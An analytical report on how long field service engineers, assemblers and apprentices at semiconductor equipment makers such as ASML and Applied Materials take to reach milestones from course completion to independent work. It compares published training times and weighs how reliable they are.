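# How long engineers and technicians at semiconductor toolmakers take to become competent, and what AI could change

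## Who builds and services chipmaking machines, and what counts as competent?

Semiconductor toolmakers design, build and maintain the machines used in chip factories, or fabs. Chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel buy these machines, called tools, and the toolmakers' engineers install them and often maintain them for decades. According to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, the market reached $136.2 billion that year, up 13% from 2024, and AI spending drove much of the growth. The Dutch company ASML was the largest supplier. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron made up the rest of the top five. All five need people who can assemble, test, install and repair very complicated equipment, and each of these skills takes time to learn.

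Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and repeat much the same sequence for each layer. Deposition tools lay down a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. The chipmaker coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, and a lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto it. Etch tools then use reactive gases to remove unwanted material, leaving the circuit pattern. Between steps, metrology and inspection tools measure the pattern and check for defects. The whole process takes hundreds of steps, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025.

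ASML mainly makes lithography machines and is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Its deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines still print most layers. Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials dominate etch, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Semiconductor Processing Equipment Market Growth 2025-2031*. Applied Materials is also a major maker of deposition tools, and KLA specialises in inspection.

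### One machine, from module to maintenance

ASML publishes enough about its jobs for an outsider to follow a lithography machine through its life. Suppliers provide about 80% of the bill of materials, but ASML makes some critical subsystems itself, away from its main factory in Veldhoven, the Netherlands. *Inside the insanely clean, precise world of high-tech manufacturing* (Zatezalo, 2020), an article for the company's website, describes sites in Wilton, Connecticut, which polishes optical elements, and San Diego, which makes parts of the EUV light source. Guido Capolino, who oversaw the optical work, told Zatezalo that "the process is not absolute" and that his team had to draw on skill and experience. Such tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, also appears at most later stages.

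ASML's *EUV Assembler* job notice describes a job in Veldhoven building one type of module, a large section of a chipmaking machine. The assembler fits the parts together, adjusts them to the drawings, checks for leaks, runs high-voltage tests and confirms that the module works. The notice asks for a vocational qualification, not a university degree.

ASML's job notice *EF EXE Manufacturing Qualification* (Magnet.me, 2026) describes the rest of the factory sequence for High-NA machines, the newest generation of EUV. Teams build and test the main modules in parallel, which shortens the time needed to assemble and test each machine. The modules then go to a cabin in the cleanroom, where they are assembled into a complete machine. Test technicians adjust, calibrate and test it until it meets the customer's specification. ASML's titles for these technicians include qualification engineer and,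 for DUV machines, system performance engineer. According to ASML's *System performance engineer* notice, the DUV testers follow strict procedures and do much of their work from a laptop logged in to the machine, but they also swap parts and make adjustments by hand.

The factory then takes the working machine apart for shipping. ASML's *Assembler/Dismantle technician* job notice describes this as a separate job for EUV machines, with its own procedures and time targets. For DUV machines, one department assembles and dismantles all complete systems. An ASML manager told DHL that the largest machines need 20 trucks and fill three Boeing cargo aircraft.

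ASML can also ship a machine without first assembling it completely in the factory. In this process, called a "drop shipment" in the Magnet.me notice, the main modules go straight to the customer once they pass their factory tests, and the machine is first fully assembled and qualified in the fab. This saves a round of building and dismantling, but it moves difficult work away from the factory's specialists. Either the factory's testers travel to the fab (according to the notice, they are expected to travel for up to a tenth of their time), or field engineers must learn what the testers know.

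The installation engineer takes over at the customer's site. According to ASML's job notice for an *EUV Upgrades Installs Scanner Engineer* in Ireland, the engineer checks that the fab and materials are ready before the machine arrives. The hardware phase covers cabling, water, gas, vacuum and the first power-on. In the recovery phase, the engineer integrates and calibrates the system, runs the acceptance tests and fixes whatever fails. The machine then goes to the customer support team. A similar notice for Austin, ASML's *Upgrade Install and Relocation Engineer*, adds coaching less experienced colleagues, so installers also act as mentors who supervise learners on real work.

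After handover, a field service engineer maintains the machine, diagnoses faults and repairs them. If a fault is too hard for this first line of support, a second-line technical support engineer with deeper knowledge of the machine steps in. Job boundaries vary between companies, which makes training times harder to compare. Applied Materials calls its field service engineers customer engineers, and one of its job notices combines installation, maintenance, upgrades and training juniors in a single role. ASML tends to give installation and routine service to separate teams, though its job notices for service roles allow for some overlap.

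Service is by far the longest stage. About 95% of the systems that ASML sold in the last 30 years are still in use. Nearly all PAS 5500s, a model from the early 1990s, are still running, and ASML plans to support them until at least 2035, while the engineers who know them best retire. New service staff therefore have to learn old machines as well as new ones. ASML has over 10,000 support engineers for more than 5,000 lithography machines, or about two per machine, according to its *Customer Support* careers page. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, since the annual report's figure of around 10,000 includes applications specialists and perhaps other staff. A stopped machine costs thousands of euros per minute, according to the careers page, which presumably makes customers reluctant to let beginners practise on their machines.

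Process engineers and design engineers work alongside this sequence. A process engineer tunes settings such as gas flow and temperature until the tool produces the film or etched pattern the customer needs. Design engineers develop the next machine and upgrades for existing ones. ASML has more than 16,000 people in research and development, well above its number of support staff. It is hardest to say when design engineers become competent, because nobody can sign off their ability to design a good wafer stage the way a mentor signs off a pump replacement.

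### Why "time to competence" has no single value

ASML lists "reducing time-to-competence" among the aims of its people strategy. It neither defines competence there nor gives a figure. A single number would mean little anyway. The answer depends on the job and on the tool, and it depends on when the clock starts, since some companies count from the hiring date and others from the first day of a course. Most of all it depends on what the learner has to have achieved when the clock stops. For a field service engineer there are at least five candidates, in the order in which people usually reach them:

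1. Course finished. The learner has attended the classes and passed any tests. This is easy to count, and it is weak evidence that the person can repair anything.
2. Certified. Someone with authority has formally confirmed that the learner can do a listed set of tasks on a given tool.
3. Able to do simple maintenance. The learner carries out frequent, well-documented jobs, such as replacing worn parts on schedule, and so begins to take work off colleagues.
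4. Proficient by measured performance. The engineer's actual results, for example the speed and accuracy of repairs, reach a standard that the company has set.
5. Independent. The engineer does the normal range of work without supervision.

ASML's *Field Service Engineer* notice has a usable description of independence. The engineer can "handle most problems on his/her own", and seniors review only the end results. This is still some way from expertise, and the engineer is expected to escalate hard problems with a clear statement of what is wrong.

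The milestones usually come in this order, but there are exceptions. Certification often comes in levels, and when the lowest level covers only simple maintenance, the second and third milestones nearly coincide. A slow but careful engineer might work alone before reaching the company's standard for speed. Because certification applies to a particular tool, an experienced engineer goes back to the second milestone, or even the first, when a fab brings in a new model.

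### How Applied Materials measures it

Applied Materials has described its system in more detail than most toolmakers, so it makes a good worked example. The company had more than 8,000 field service engineers when it explained its certification scheme in Training magazine's *Path to Productivity*, an article that reports results for fiscal 2022. The scheme has five levels:

| Level | Work that the engineer is certified to do |
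|---|---|
| 1 | Simple daily tasks and frequent preventive maintenance, or moving in and connecting a new tool |
| 2 | Starting up a newly installed tool |
| 3 | Normal and advanced daily shift work, preventive maintenance and common repairs |
| 4 | Analysis of advanced or rare problems, advanced installation, support for the shift lead |
| 5 | Specialist work on particular technologies, products or advanced services |

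Someone at Level 1 already does useful work but cannot yet be left alone with a broken tool, since common repairs appear only at Level 3. Level 3 is also the closest match to independence as defined above, though the company does not draw that line. Which level counts as competent depends on where the engineer will work. A fab installing a lot of new tools needs many people at Levels 1 and 2, while one in steady production mostly needs Level 3. Certification can also lapse, and the scheme includes "bi-annual" recertification (which could mean twice a year or every two years) to check that engineers have retained what they learned.

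Applied Materials separates classroom learning from hands-on skill. During the pandemic, its instructors taught theory by video, and students worked through a separate list of practical tasks beside qualified experts. A designated expert checked each task and signed it off electronically. Students completed more than 7,000 of these remote courses in fiscal 2022, nearly one for every engineer in the field, but on average only about 10 to 20% of the field force takes part in elements of the certification scheme. Using course completions to measure competence would therefore badly overestimate how many people had become more capable on a tool.

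The factories use sign-offs too, along with software that reads the manufacturing instructions and groups the critical skills in them. When a worker reaches an instruction that needs one of those skills, the software lists the trainers qualified to teach it. New employees must get a sign-off before they do the task. Within a year of the launch, reports of faulty material fell by more than 9%, according to Training magazine's *Eye on Innovation*. The figure comes from the company and has no comparison group.

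Certification records which tasks an engineer may do. Applied Materials uses a separate score to track how well the engineer does them. Originally, local mentors rated the engineer on each of hundreds of tasks, from 0 to 3. A score below 1 meant "in progress", from 1 up to 2 "capable", from 2 up to 3 "proficient", and 3 "expert". This was laborious and relied on mentors at different sites applying the same standards.

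The company has since replaced it with an automated score, which a model calculates from records of corrective maintenance, the repairs that engineers make when a tool fails. The inputs include speed, accuracy and repetition, and the score also takes account of the engineer's job grade and the equipment they are certified to support. To check the model, the training department compared its results with hand scores for more than 800 engineers, over a tenth of the total. The automated scores averaged 2.03 and the hand scores 1.99, both almost exactly on the line between capable and proficient.

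That is decent evidence that the model is not too generous or too harsh overall, but much weaker evidence that it judges individuals correctly. If it rated half the group a full point too high and the other half a full point too low, the averages would still agree. Training magazine mentions a desired error margin but doesn't give its size, or report how closely the two scores matched for each person. The department also made the comparison after fine-tuning the model. If it used the same hand scores for the tuning, the tuning itself produced some of the agreement.

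A score built from repairs leaves out installation and preventive maintenance, where beginners spend much of their time, so it probably rests on little data in a new engineer's first months. It also compares engineers with peers at the same grade, so the standard may rise as those peers improve. Still, the company can now calculate the score the same way at every site, and it uses the results for a quarterly "time to proficiency" report on new hires. The report is probably more reliable for tracking changes in how fast new hires learn than for identifying the day any one of them became competent.

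### Why learning time matters for chip supply

A fab's output depends on how many machines it has and how many hours they run. Assemblers and testers affect how many machines leave the toolmaker's factory, installation engineers affect how soon those machines start work, and service engineers affect how much of the time they are running. If any of these groups is too small, hiring helps only once the new people reach the milestone their job requires. Learning time then becomes part of the delay between deciding to expand and getting the extra chips. Faster training would change little if parts, cleanroom space or orders run short first. Which of these limits output today is a separate question.

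ASML expects chipmakers worldwide to add capacity for an average of 780,000 wafers a month each year from 2025 to 2030, and it reports that demand from AI is growing faster than it first projected. It sold 535 systems in 2025. At about two support staff per machine, that many new machines would require roughly a thousand more people, or fewer if some of them replace old machines or need less attention.

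## How long does a service engineer take to become competent?

Toolmakers' published figures range from about two months to a year and a half, mostly because the companies measured different things and their engineers were learning different machines.

ASML's best-known figure appears in ASML (2020), which announced an EUV training centre in Taiwan. Reuters' *ASML Launches Engineering Academy in Phoenix* (2025), on the opening of a similar centre in Arizona, gives another. Two recent ASML job notices, one for EUV installers in Europe and one for Taiwan titled *EUV Field Service Engineer (F25)*, give the length of a new engineer's first training period. Applied Materials has supplied figures for award write-ups, beginning with Training magazine's *Training Top 125 Best Practice* on fiscal 2019. It gives others in its recruitment material, including a 2025 brochure, *Field Service Engineer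 Program*, and an August 2026 job notice, *Applied Early Career Program*. KLA describes its courses on its website. The only public figure for Lam Research seems to be in a job notice, *Field Service Engineer, International Training Assignment (Taiwan)*. Tokyo Electron appears to have published none.

| Milestone | Company and job | Time | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course finished | KLA, service engineers and installers | Up to 12 weeks | Undated | KLA |
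| Course finished | Applied Materials, service engineers | 8–10 weeks for many products, plus 2–4 weeks of practice for some | Fiscal 2019 | Training magazine |
| Certified | Applied Materials, new service engineers | 133 days from hire (goal: 150) | Fiscal 2019 | Training magazine |
| Certified | Applied Materials, US graduates | 3 months | 2025 | Applied Materials |
| Able to do simple maintenance | ASML, service engineers | 3–6 months | 2025 | Reuters |
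| Proficient by measured performance | Applied Materials, new service engineers | 190 days, down from 200 | Fiscal 2024 | Training magazine |
| Graduate programme finished | Applied Materials, field process engineers | 6–8 months | Fiscal 2022 | Training magazine |
| Early-career programme finished | Applied Materials, service engineers | 6–8 months | 2026 | Applied Materials |
| First training period finished | ASML, EUV installers in Europe | 1 year | 2026 | ASML |
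| First training period finished | ASML, EUV service engineers in Taiwan | 1 year | 2026 | ASML |
| First training period finished | Lam Research, service engineers for Arizona | 1 year | Undated | Lam Research |
| Independent | ASML, EUV engineers | 18 months from novice | 2020 | ASML |

The longest time in the table is almost ten times the shortest, but times for the same milestone are much closer. Course lengths differ by less than a factor of two, as do the two certification times.

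Most of these numbers could describe the same engineer at different stages. Suppose Applied Materials hires someone on 1 January and she progresses at the published pace. If her course starts immediately, she finishes it and the extra practice between mid-March and early April. She gets her certification in mid-May, reaches the company's performance standard in early July and completes the early-career programme in July or August. If she had joined ASML to work on EUV machines instead, the company would not have expected her to work independently until the middle of the following year.

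### Courses take about three months

KLA's 12 weeks are hands-on training on a particular product. At Applied Materials, the practice added in fiscal 2019 brings the total for high-volume products to between 10 and 14 weeks, and students first take up to 28 web courses of about an hour each. ASML publishes no total, but according to its notice for first-line field service engineers, new hires spend 25% of the first year, or about 13 weeks, travelling for training. They start with four weeks of training away from their site and may go on further courses of two to seven weeks. So the three companies give new engineers about the same amount of formal teaching, although their machines are very different.

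That is teaching time, and the calendar time can be much longer. ASML spreads its courses over the year, so an engineer may not finish the last one for many months. KLA says its 12 weeks start when new hires receive their laptops, but it also describes months of online coursework before they go to a training centre. It is unclear whether the 12 weeks include that coursework. Many KLA engineers presumably need more than one course, since the company has more than 200 types of product. Its 3,000-plus service engineers support about 50,000 installed tools, an average of up to about 16 each, and more than half of those tools are over 18 years old.

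ASML tells American applicants in *Become a customer support engineer* that most of the learning happens at the customer's site. In Japan, Applied Materials sends recruits to customers' sites quickly. They get a month of general training for working life and a month of technical training, then learn on the job, according to the company's notice for customer engineers, *カスタマーエンジニア* (2026). They also take courses on particular tools, often abroad.

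Yudai Yamaguchi, a chemistry graduate who services Applied Materials' tools in Japan, described starting out in the job in the trade-journal column *教えて！社会人ライフ !!* (2026). At first he could not read a tool's circuit diagrams or gas piping drawings, or picture the steps of a job. He learned gradually through daily work and now diagnoses faults and suggests improvements, though he still escalates the hardest faults. He does not mention how long it took.

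Where course places are scarce, an engineer may be quite capable on a tool before finishing any course on it. In Glassdoor's *Good job despite flaws* (2014), an anonymous Tokyo Electron field service engineer complained of working for "well over a year" before the company considered offering a training class. This is one old review, so it is very weak evidence about Tokyo Electron today.

### Simple maintenance comes within three to six months

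Reuters' range for simple maintenance at ASML is the only published figure for that milestone. Reuters does not attribute it to a named person or give separate figures for EUV and DUV machines. ASML's own announcement (ASML, 2025) says the Phoenix centre trains people on both, and on metrology and inspection systems, but gives no learning times. The range is plausible, since the time Applied Materials needs to certify new hires falls within it, but the range may be an average across quite different machines.

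A "simple" task may also be simple only compared with other work on the same machine. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, and a large mirror called the collector gathers that light. In its *CS* notice for EUV technicians in Tainan, ASML classes reloading the tin and replacing certain pumps as basic tasks, and replacing the collector as an advanced one. An engineer might reload tin within a few months of joining but wait much longer before handling a collector.

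### Why 133 days and 190 days are not a slowdown

Applied Materials certified new hires in 133 days in fiscal 2019, and its new hires took 190 days to become proficient in fiscal 2024. These are different milestones, so the figures don't show that training slowed. Certification allows an engineer to make repairs, and the company scores her proficiency from her repair record, so proficiency should come later, and a gap of eight weeks is plausible. The only like-for-like trend here is in time to proficiency, which fell 5%, from 200 to 190 days.

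Neither number is entirely clear. Training magazine doesn't say which of Applied Materials' five certification levels a new hire reaches in 133 days, or whether that level includes common repairs.

The 133-day goal probably refers to a low level. In calendar days, it is 19 weeks. After 10 to 14 weeks of course and practice, only five to nine weeks remain for induction, travel, waiting for a course to begin and getting tasks signed off. The company had 625 active certifications and more than 60,000 separate tasks, or roughly a hundred tasks per certification. Completing one such list in 133 days would be a good result for a beginner, even without learning to diagnose common failures. If the company counts working days, the goal is about six months and a higher level is more plausible, but a goal set in days "from hire date" probably means calendar days.

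The three-month certification in the 2025 brochure is a little shorter still. Applied Materials may have sped up its training since 2019, or the three months may not include the time between hiring and the start of training. The brochure was also aimed at people with a bachelor's degree in engineering or a related field, who might learn the theory more quickly than the average recruit.

We don't know what score a new hire must reach to count as proficient in the time-to-proficiency measure. The average engineer scored almost exactly at the bottom of the company's "proficient" band, so if new hires had to reach the same band, a typical recruit would match the average engineer after little more than six months. That seems unlikely, because the recruit would not yet have seen most of the faults a tool can develop. The standard is probably easier for beginners, since the score takes account of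 job grade. If so, 190 days is how long a new hire takes to become proficient at a beginner's job.

Applied Materials valued the ten-day improvement at more than $2 million, or more than $200,000 for each day. If a new engineer costs $400 a day, that corresponds to about 500 hires. The $400 is a guess, somewhat above a day's pay at the $27 to $37.40 an hour that the company offers in its 2026 American notice. With a few hundred hires a year, a 5% change could easily come from a different mix of tools or more experienced recruits.

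### Working alone takes longest, especially on EUV

ASML's 18 months is the only published figure for how long a service engineer takes to become fully independent. The company defined it as the time needed to take someone "from a novice to a mature engineer who can work independently". It gave the figure in August 2020, three years after it shipped its first production-ready EUV system to TSMC, so few groups of engineers can have completed 18 months on production machines by then. ASML has since opened more training centres and learned a lot about how these machines fail, which should make learning faster. It has also introduced new models, which add to what an engineer has to know. No newer figure for EUV seems to be public.

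The two job notices from 2026 suggest that the time has not fallen sharply. EUV installers in Europe spend their first year on training blocks abroad and on-the-job training at customer sites, with more than 80% international travel, and begin carrying out installation projects in the second year. New EUV service engineers for Taichung must first train on the job in Kaohsiung for a year. The notices fit the 2020 figure if engineers need another six months to gain confidence after the year of training, but they fit a total of 12 or 24 months almost as well.

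Learning may not be the only reason for the year in Kaohsiung. "F25" in the job title probably refers to TSMC's Fab 25 in Taichung, which is still under construction. If so, ASML may be sending people to Kaohsiung partly because there are no machines for them to service in Taichung yet.

Lam Research's year in Taiwan is even harder to interpret. Its recruits go there before moving to Arizona to support TSMC, and Lam advertises cross-cultural exposure alongside hands-on experience and mentoring. Learning TSMC's way of working may matter as much as learning the tools, and 12 months could simply be a convenient length for an assignment abroad. Lam evidently wants its engineers to have a year's experience before they start in Arizona, but it is unclear whether they need all of it to work alone.

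Tokyo Electron's job grades suggest that an engineer with a year's experience may still not work alone. A level I engineer needs no experience and works under direct supervision, according to the company's *Attn* (2025), a notice for a job fair at an American army base. At level II, applicants need a year of relevant industry experience and supervision is "moderate", according to its *Field Service/Start-Up Engineer*. But the minimum experience required of applicants is a poor guide to how long people spend at level I.

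Applied Materials appears to train service engineers much faster. According to a job advertisement for its 2026 early-career programme, recruits should have "the skills needed to work independently in the field" after six to eight months of classroom, laboratory and on-the-job training. This is an aim, and the company doesn't report how many recruits achieve it. According to the same advertisement, new engineers partner with senior colleagues and diagnose faults with mentors' guidance.

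Some real difference from EUV would still be unsurprising. In Training magazine, Applied Materials put the average cost of acquiring and maintaining a piece of equipment at $3.5 million to $15 million. ASML's most advanced EUV machines cost about $400 million each, according to Reuters. Price is a crude measure of how hard a machine is to repair, but the gap is very large.

The 2026 programme is also at least twice as long as the three-month training in Applied Materials' 2025 brochure. The company may have changed what it counts as training, or whom it hires, so the longer programme doesn't necessarily mean that people are learning more slowly. The 2026 programme explicitly includes on-the-job training and is open to people with a trade certificate or military technical training as well as graduates.

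Engineers take much longer to become independent than to finish a course, partly because they meet many faults only when they happen. ASML's first-line engineers work 12-hour shifts on three or four days a week, so each is at the fab for a quarter of all hours. In a hypothetical fab with ten machines, a fault that affects each machine once every two years would occur five times a year, and a given engineer would be on shift for one or two of those. After a year, she may have watched a colleague fix it once. Real tools have many uncommon faults, and no course can include them all. Applied Materials' extra practice in 2019 concentrated on the activities that took up the most labour hours, which is sensible but leaves the rare problems for later.

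ASML has published no training time for High-NA EUV. Reuters reported in November 2025 that engineers for these machines would train in the Netherlands for the time being, while customers were still qualifying the machines for production. Korean reports on the February 2026 opening of ASML's training centre in Hwaseong disagree about whether the curriculum already included High-NA. Asia Business Daily's *3,100-Square-Meter Facility Within Hwaseong Campus* reported that it did, while Digital Today reported that ASML would add it later. The first people to learn High-NA are probably experienced EUV engineers, so their training time would reveal little about how long a beginner needs.

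### Field process engineers

Applied Materials' graduate programme for field process engineers takes six to eight months and includes web courses, classes, hands-on instruction, simulators and independent projects. It prepares people to tune the tool's process for customers, so its length doesn't measure how long it takes to learn to repair the tool. Israel Ne'eman, who runs field technology training at the company, told Training magazine that graduates of the programme can immediately deliver the same results as an employee with more than two years' experience. The company estimated that this saved more than $8 million in a year.

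If this is true, the programme does in six to eight months what otherwise takes at least 24. That three- or fourfold speed-up would far exceed the 5% improvement measured for service engineers. But the claim rests on managers' testimonials. The article contains no performance scores, no definition of "equivalent results" and no comparison with similar graduates who skipped the programme. Managers may also remember the best graduates most clearly, or compare them with longer-serving colleagues who do harder work. The testimonials are decent evidence that managers like the programme, but they barely support the claim that it saves 16 months or more. They do suggest, indirectly, that Applied Materials considers two years a normal time for a process engineer to become fully useful.

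### How far to trust the figures

Nearly all of these numbers come from companies with an interest in how they look. ASML gave its 18 months while explaining why a new local training centre would save time and money, so it had reason to stress how hard its machines are to learn. Applied Materials' 133 and 190 days come from write-ups for training awards, where a company has reason to show how fast its people learn. The real difference between the two companies is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the published one. Recruiters like to promise both plenty of teaching and a quick route to responsible work.

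Companies can also choose a different measure for each award write-up. Applied Materials reported time to certification for fiscal 2019 and time to proficiency for fiscal 2024, so outsiders cannot tell whether certification has become faster. The numbers are not always consistent either. For fiscal 2019, Training magazine reported that labour hours fell 18.5% after training, but the averages it gave, 9.7 hours before and 8.3 after, show a fall of about 14%. The two results may cover different groups of engineers or jobs, but the magazine did not explain the difference.

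Applied Materials' 133-day average probably covers only the recruits who got certified, which leaves out anyone who quit or failed along the way. A planner needs to know how many hires it takes to produce one independent engineer, and no toolmaker publishes that. Applied Materials cites industry-average retention of about 82% in fiscal 2022 and 90% in fiscal 2023. At those rates, between 15 and 26 of every 100 recruits would leave within 18 months. Applied Materials reports retention well above the average, which would reduce the loss, but new recruits often leave at higher rates than established staff.

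It is nearly as unclear how much experience trainees start with. Clayton Patch, who heads ASML's American customer support, told Reuters that people who had worked on fighter jets in the US Navy or Air Force were often ideal candidates. KLA's new service engineers already have technical backgrounds, while Tokyo Electron accepts people with a high school diploma and no experience. ASML's notice for Taichung is open to candidates with zero to nine years of experience, all of whom have to do the year in Kaohsiung. ASML's 18-month figure is for a "novice", which could mean an engineer with ten years on DUV machines who is new to EUV. If ASML meant such people, a complete beginner would need longer.

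The number of field service engineers a company employs doesn't show how many can work alone, because the title covers different levels of independence. ASML's field service engineers in Taichung work "under limited supervision", but in a Korean notice ASML uses the same title for someone who does basic, pre-defined maintenance under supervision.

### A range for each milestone

The ranges below are for a new hire with some technical background who is learning their first type of tool. All ranges except those for courses count from the hiring date.

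| Milestone | Likely range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Course finished | 8–14 weeks of teaching, sometimes spread over a year | Fairly high: figures from three companies agree |
| Certified | 3–5 months | Moderate for Applied Materials, although the level is unknown; low for other companies |
| Able to do simple maintenance | 3–6 months | Moderate: one unattributed range for ASML, which fits Applied Materials' certification times |
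| Proficient by measured performance | 6–7 months | Moderate for Applied Materials' own standard; no evidence for other companies |
| Independent, on etch, deposition or inspection tools | 6–12 months | Low: the lower end is a recruiter's aim and the upper end is partly a guess |
| Independent, on EUV | 12–24 months, with 18 the best single estimate | Low to moderate: one figure from 2020 and two compatible job notices from 2026 |
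| Independent, on High-NA EUV | Unknown | No published figure |

A reasonable estimate is that field process engineers at Applied Materials finish initial training in six to eight months, but there is no good evidence on when they become independent. No toolmaker publishes how long an experienced engineer takes to learn another of its tools. That time is probably shorter than any of the times to independence above, and it matters a good deal to a company that can move people from old machines to new ones.

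## How long do the people who assemble and design the machines take?

The only training time that a toolmaker seems to have published for factory technicians is two years, for an Applied Materials apprenticeship open to people straight out of high school. ASML gives no figure for its assemblers, who usually arrive with a vocational qualification and some experience. Evidence is even scarcer for the engineers who develop machines and processes. The best is a small experiment at Lam Research, in which engineers with more than seven years' experience made the same progress as beginners for about half the cost.

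### Assemblers and testers at ASML

A new technician in Veldhoven trains at the ASML Academy and then builds machines beside experienced colleagues. According to ASML's *Technician cleanroom* job posting, recruits are "ready for the job" after the academy and then grow into it gradually. ASML doesn't say how long either stage lasts.

The academy's 7,000-square-metre building on an industrial campus in Eindhoven opened around 2023. Before that, trainees had to use production facilities in Veldhoven, according to IO+'s *ASML opens Academy at Brainport Industries Campus*. In Eindhoven they can practise in virtual reality, in software and on real hardware with a few dummy parts. Henri Jaspers, who designs the curriculum, told IO+ that people can now start training earlier and without disturbing production. That probably saves some waiting, but he didn't say how long training took before or after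 the move.

In a TU Delft master's thesis written at ASML, *The optimization of ASML's Training Center regarding efficiency and effectiveness*, Muijters (2023) described how the centre would train service engineers for High-NA machines. A complete machine was too expensive to set aside for training, so the engineers would practise on simplified versions of its parts. The curriculum has 350 service actions, such as replacing a component. Each action takes the machine through a series of defined states. States that recur in many different actions make up about 75% of the training, so learning one action should make the next easier to learn. The whole curriculum was to take nine weeks, about as long as other toolmakers' service courses.

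Assemblers may need less teaching than that, because each learns only part of the build. They also get to use new skills sooner, since they repeat a planned sequence with every machine, while a service engineer may wait months for a particular fault. Muijters asked 14 people about ASML's training for the previous generation of EUV machines. Most were engineers who had recently completed it, and the rest were trainers and knowledge managers. On average, they put engineers' confidence at 72% during training and 56% back in the field. One of them blamed the lack of chances to apply new skills immediately. The sample is small and confidence is a poor measure of skill, but the explanation makes sense.

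A reasonable guess is that someone with vocational training can do simple assembly within weeks and build one type of module with little supervision after three to nine months. Test technicians probably need longer, because they have to work out why a complete machine misses its specification, which is more like fault diagnosis than assembly. According to ASML's *Assembler Technician* notice, assemblers can move into areas such as qualification and troubleshooting as they gain experience. But ASML also uses the notice to recruit directly into test teams, so test technicians evidently don't need years of assembly work first.

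### What ASML's experience requirements reveal

ASML asks for very different amounts of experience for similar jobs. Its *High Tech Assembler* notice lists production experience as only a plus for a DUV assembler. ASML wants at least one year of precision work from people who build the bottom module of an EUV machine. The Assembler Technician job requires two years of experience with machines or technical equipment, which need not be in the chip industry. ASML calls hands-on experience in high-tech production or customer service "essential" for assembling and dismantling complete EUV machines, but sets no minimum length.

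The most demanding job notice is for an assembler who would ideally have two years at ASML and four in precision assembly. ASML's *EF Module Build Assembler* notice uses the same wording. The company will consider people with less experience for both jobs.

ASML uses the "two years at ASML" requirement to choose between applicants. It doesn't show how long the new job takes to learn, because training for that job starts after they are chosen. Jobs that require more experience don't necessarily pay more, either. The assembler with two years at ASML would earn €47,500 to €53,500 a year before shift allowance, the same range as an Assembler Technician who has never worked in the chip industry. The bottom-module job pays €52,500 to €59,000 and requires only one year's experience. The notices show little more than that ASML thinks it can train people with a vocational diploma and a year or two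 of practical work, and sometimes less.

ASML also has work-study jobs, in which it pays for a technician's education as well as a salary, but it does not guarantee a contract afterwards. The only factory-related course with a published length takes ten days, according to Brainport Eindhoven's *Strengthen the chain by training together* (2026). It teaches existing staff of ASML and its suppliers to improve their processes, so its length does not show how long beginners take to train.

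### Applied Materials' apprenticeships

Applied Materials has had to be more specific because it registers its apprenticeships with the American authorities, who approve their length, classes and wages. Its standards for hardware technicians in Santa Clara, California, accompany Giacomotto's *Apprenticeship Program Summary Sheet* (2024). The company planned to take 20 apprentices, who must be at least 18 and have a high school diploma or the equivalent.

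The apprenticeship lasts two years and includes 2,736 hours of learning on the job and at least 144 hours of classes a year. The listed courses at Mission College add up to 348 hours, somewhat more than the minimum, and cover electronic measurement, troubleshooting, analog circuits, motors and some mathematics. At work, a mentor initials each of 57 competencies when the apprentice has mastered it. The wage rises with the share completed:

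| Competencies demonstrated | Planned time from start | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 months | $22.40 |
| 25% | 6 months | $23.00 |
| 50% | 12 months | $24.00 |
| 75% | 18 months | $25.00 |
| 100% | 24 months | $27.00 |

Applied Materials probably did not measure this apparent learning curve. The 2,736 hours allow exactly 48 hours for each competency, although these range from following lubrication guidelines to finding the root cause of a manufacturing problem. None of them mentions wafers, vacuum or any particular chipmaking tool. The chipmaker Micron requires 2,746 hours on the job from its technician apprentices, according to American Compass, a think tank. Two companies in different businesses are unlikely to have arrived at almost the same number independently, so both probably started from a standard template.

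The two-year apprenticeship is therefore better evidence of how long a school leaver takes to become a qualified manufacturing technician than of how long it takes to learn to build an etch tool. An ASML recruit arrives from vocational school already knowing much of what the apprentice has to learn, such as how to read technical drawings and use measuring instruments. Apprentices also do useful work long before they finish. Employers would be unlikely to start them on 83% of the final wage if they produced almost nothing for most of the two years, although employers in Silicon Valley could hardly pay much less in any case.

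Some apprentices will take more or less time than planned. The 2,736 hours would fill only about 16 months of full-time work, and the standards give mastering the competencies priority over completing the hours. Applied Materials can also give credit for previous experience, but everyone must spend at least six months in the programme. Micron's apprentices usually take two years, but the time ranges from 18 to 36 months, partly because Micron lets them work as few as 32 hours a week around their classes.

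The California standards require one skilled worker for every apprentice. That worker must be at the second technician grade or higher and have at least three years' experience. Applied Materials evidently considers three years' experience enough for someone to teach the job, so most technicians presumably learn to do it alone sooner.

Applied Materials began its first registered apprenticeship in Texas in 2022, for technicians and assemblers. Its partners included Austin Community College, and apprentices advance by demonstrating skills, according to Training Industry (2022). The programme was the first registered apprenticeship at a toolmaker in the United States, according to TMCnet (2024). Clara Neri-Mejia, a manufacturing training manager at the company, said in the Texas Workforce Commission's *ApprenticeshipTexas Helps Applied Materials Build Skilled Talent Pipelines* (2025) that the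 programme's consistent standard lets technicians trained in Austin work throughout the company. The commission credits the programme with getting technicians started quickly but doesn't give its duration or completion rate.

A Tokyo Electron subsidiary in Minnesota announced a similar apprenticeship two days after Applied Materials did, according to PR Newswire's *An innovative program to anchor technician training* (2022). Both toolmakers also helped Austin Community College develop a much shorter course, which prepares existing workers for technician jobs in four full-time weeks. Cockrell School of Engineering's *UT, ACC, Texas Institute for Electronics to Launch Semiconductor Training Center* describes the content as foundational skills. Four weeks could plausibly prepare someone to start the job, but is unlikely to take them further than that.

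### Signing off one critical task at a time

An apprentice qualifies once, after about two years, but Applied Materials checks its factory workers' skills task by task. Under its OJT2 software, new employees need a trainer's sign-off before they do critical tasks. The software then monitors both the worker's performance and the trainer's, according to Training magazine. Managers can also compare the skills needed to build a machine with those their staff have.

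A beginner can therefore do non-critical work almost from the first day and take on critical tasks one by one. Such training has no single end date, and a factory could manage with fairly inexperienced people as long as their combined skills covered the whole build.

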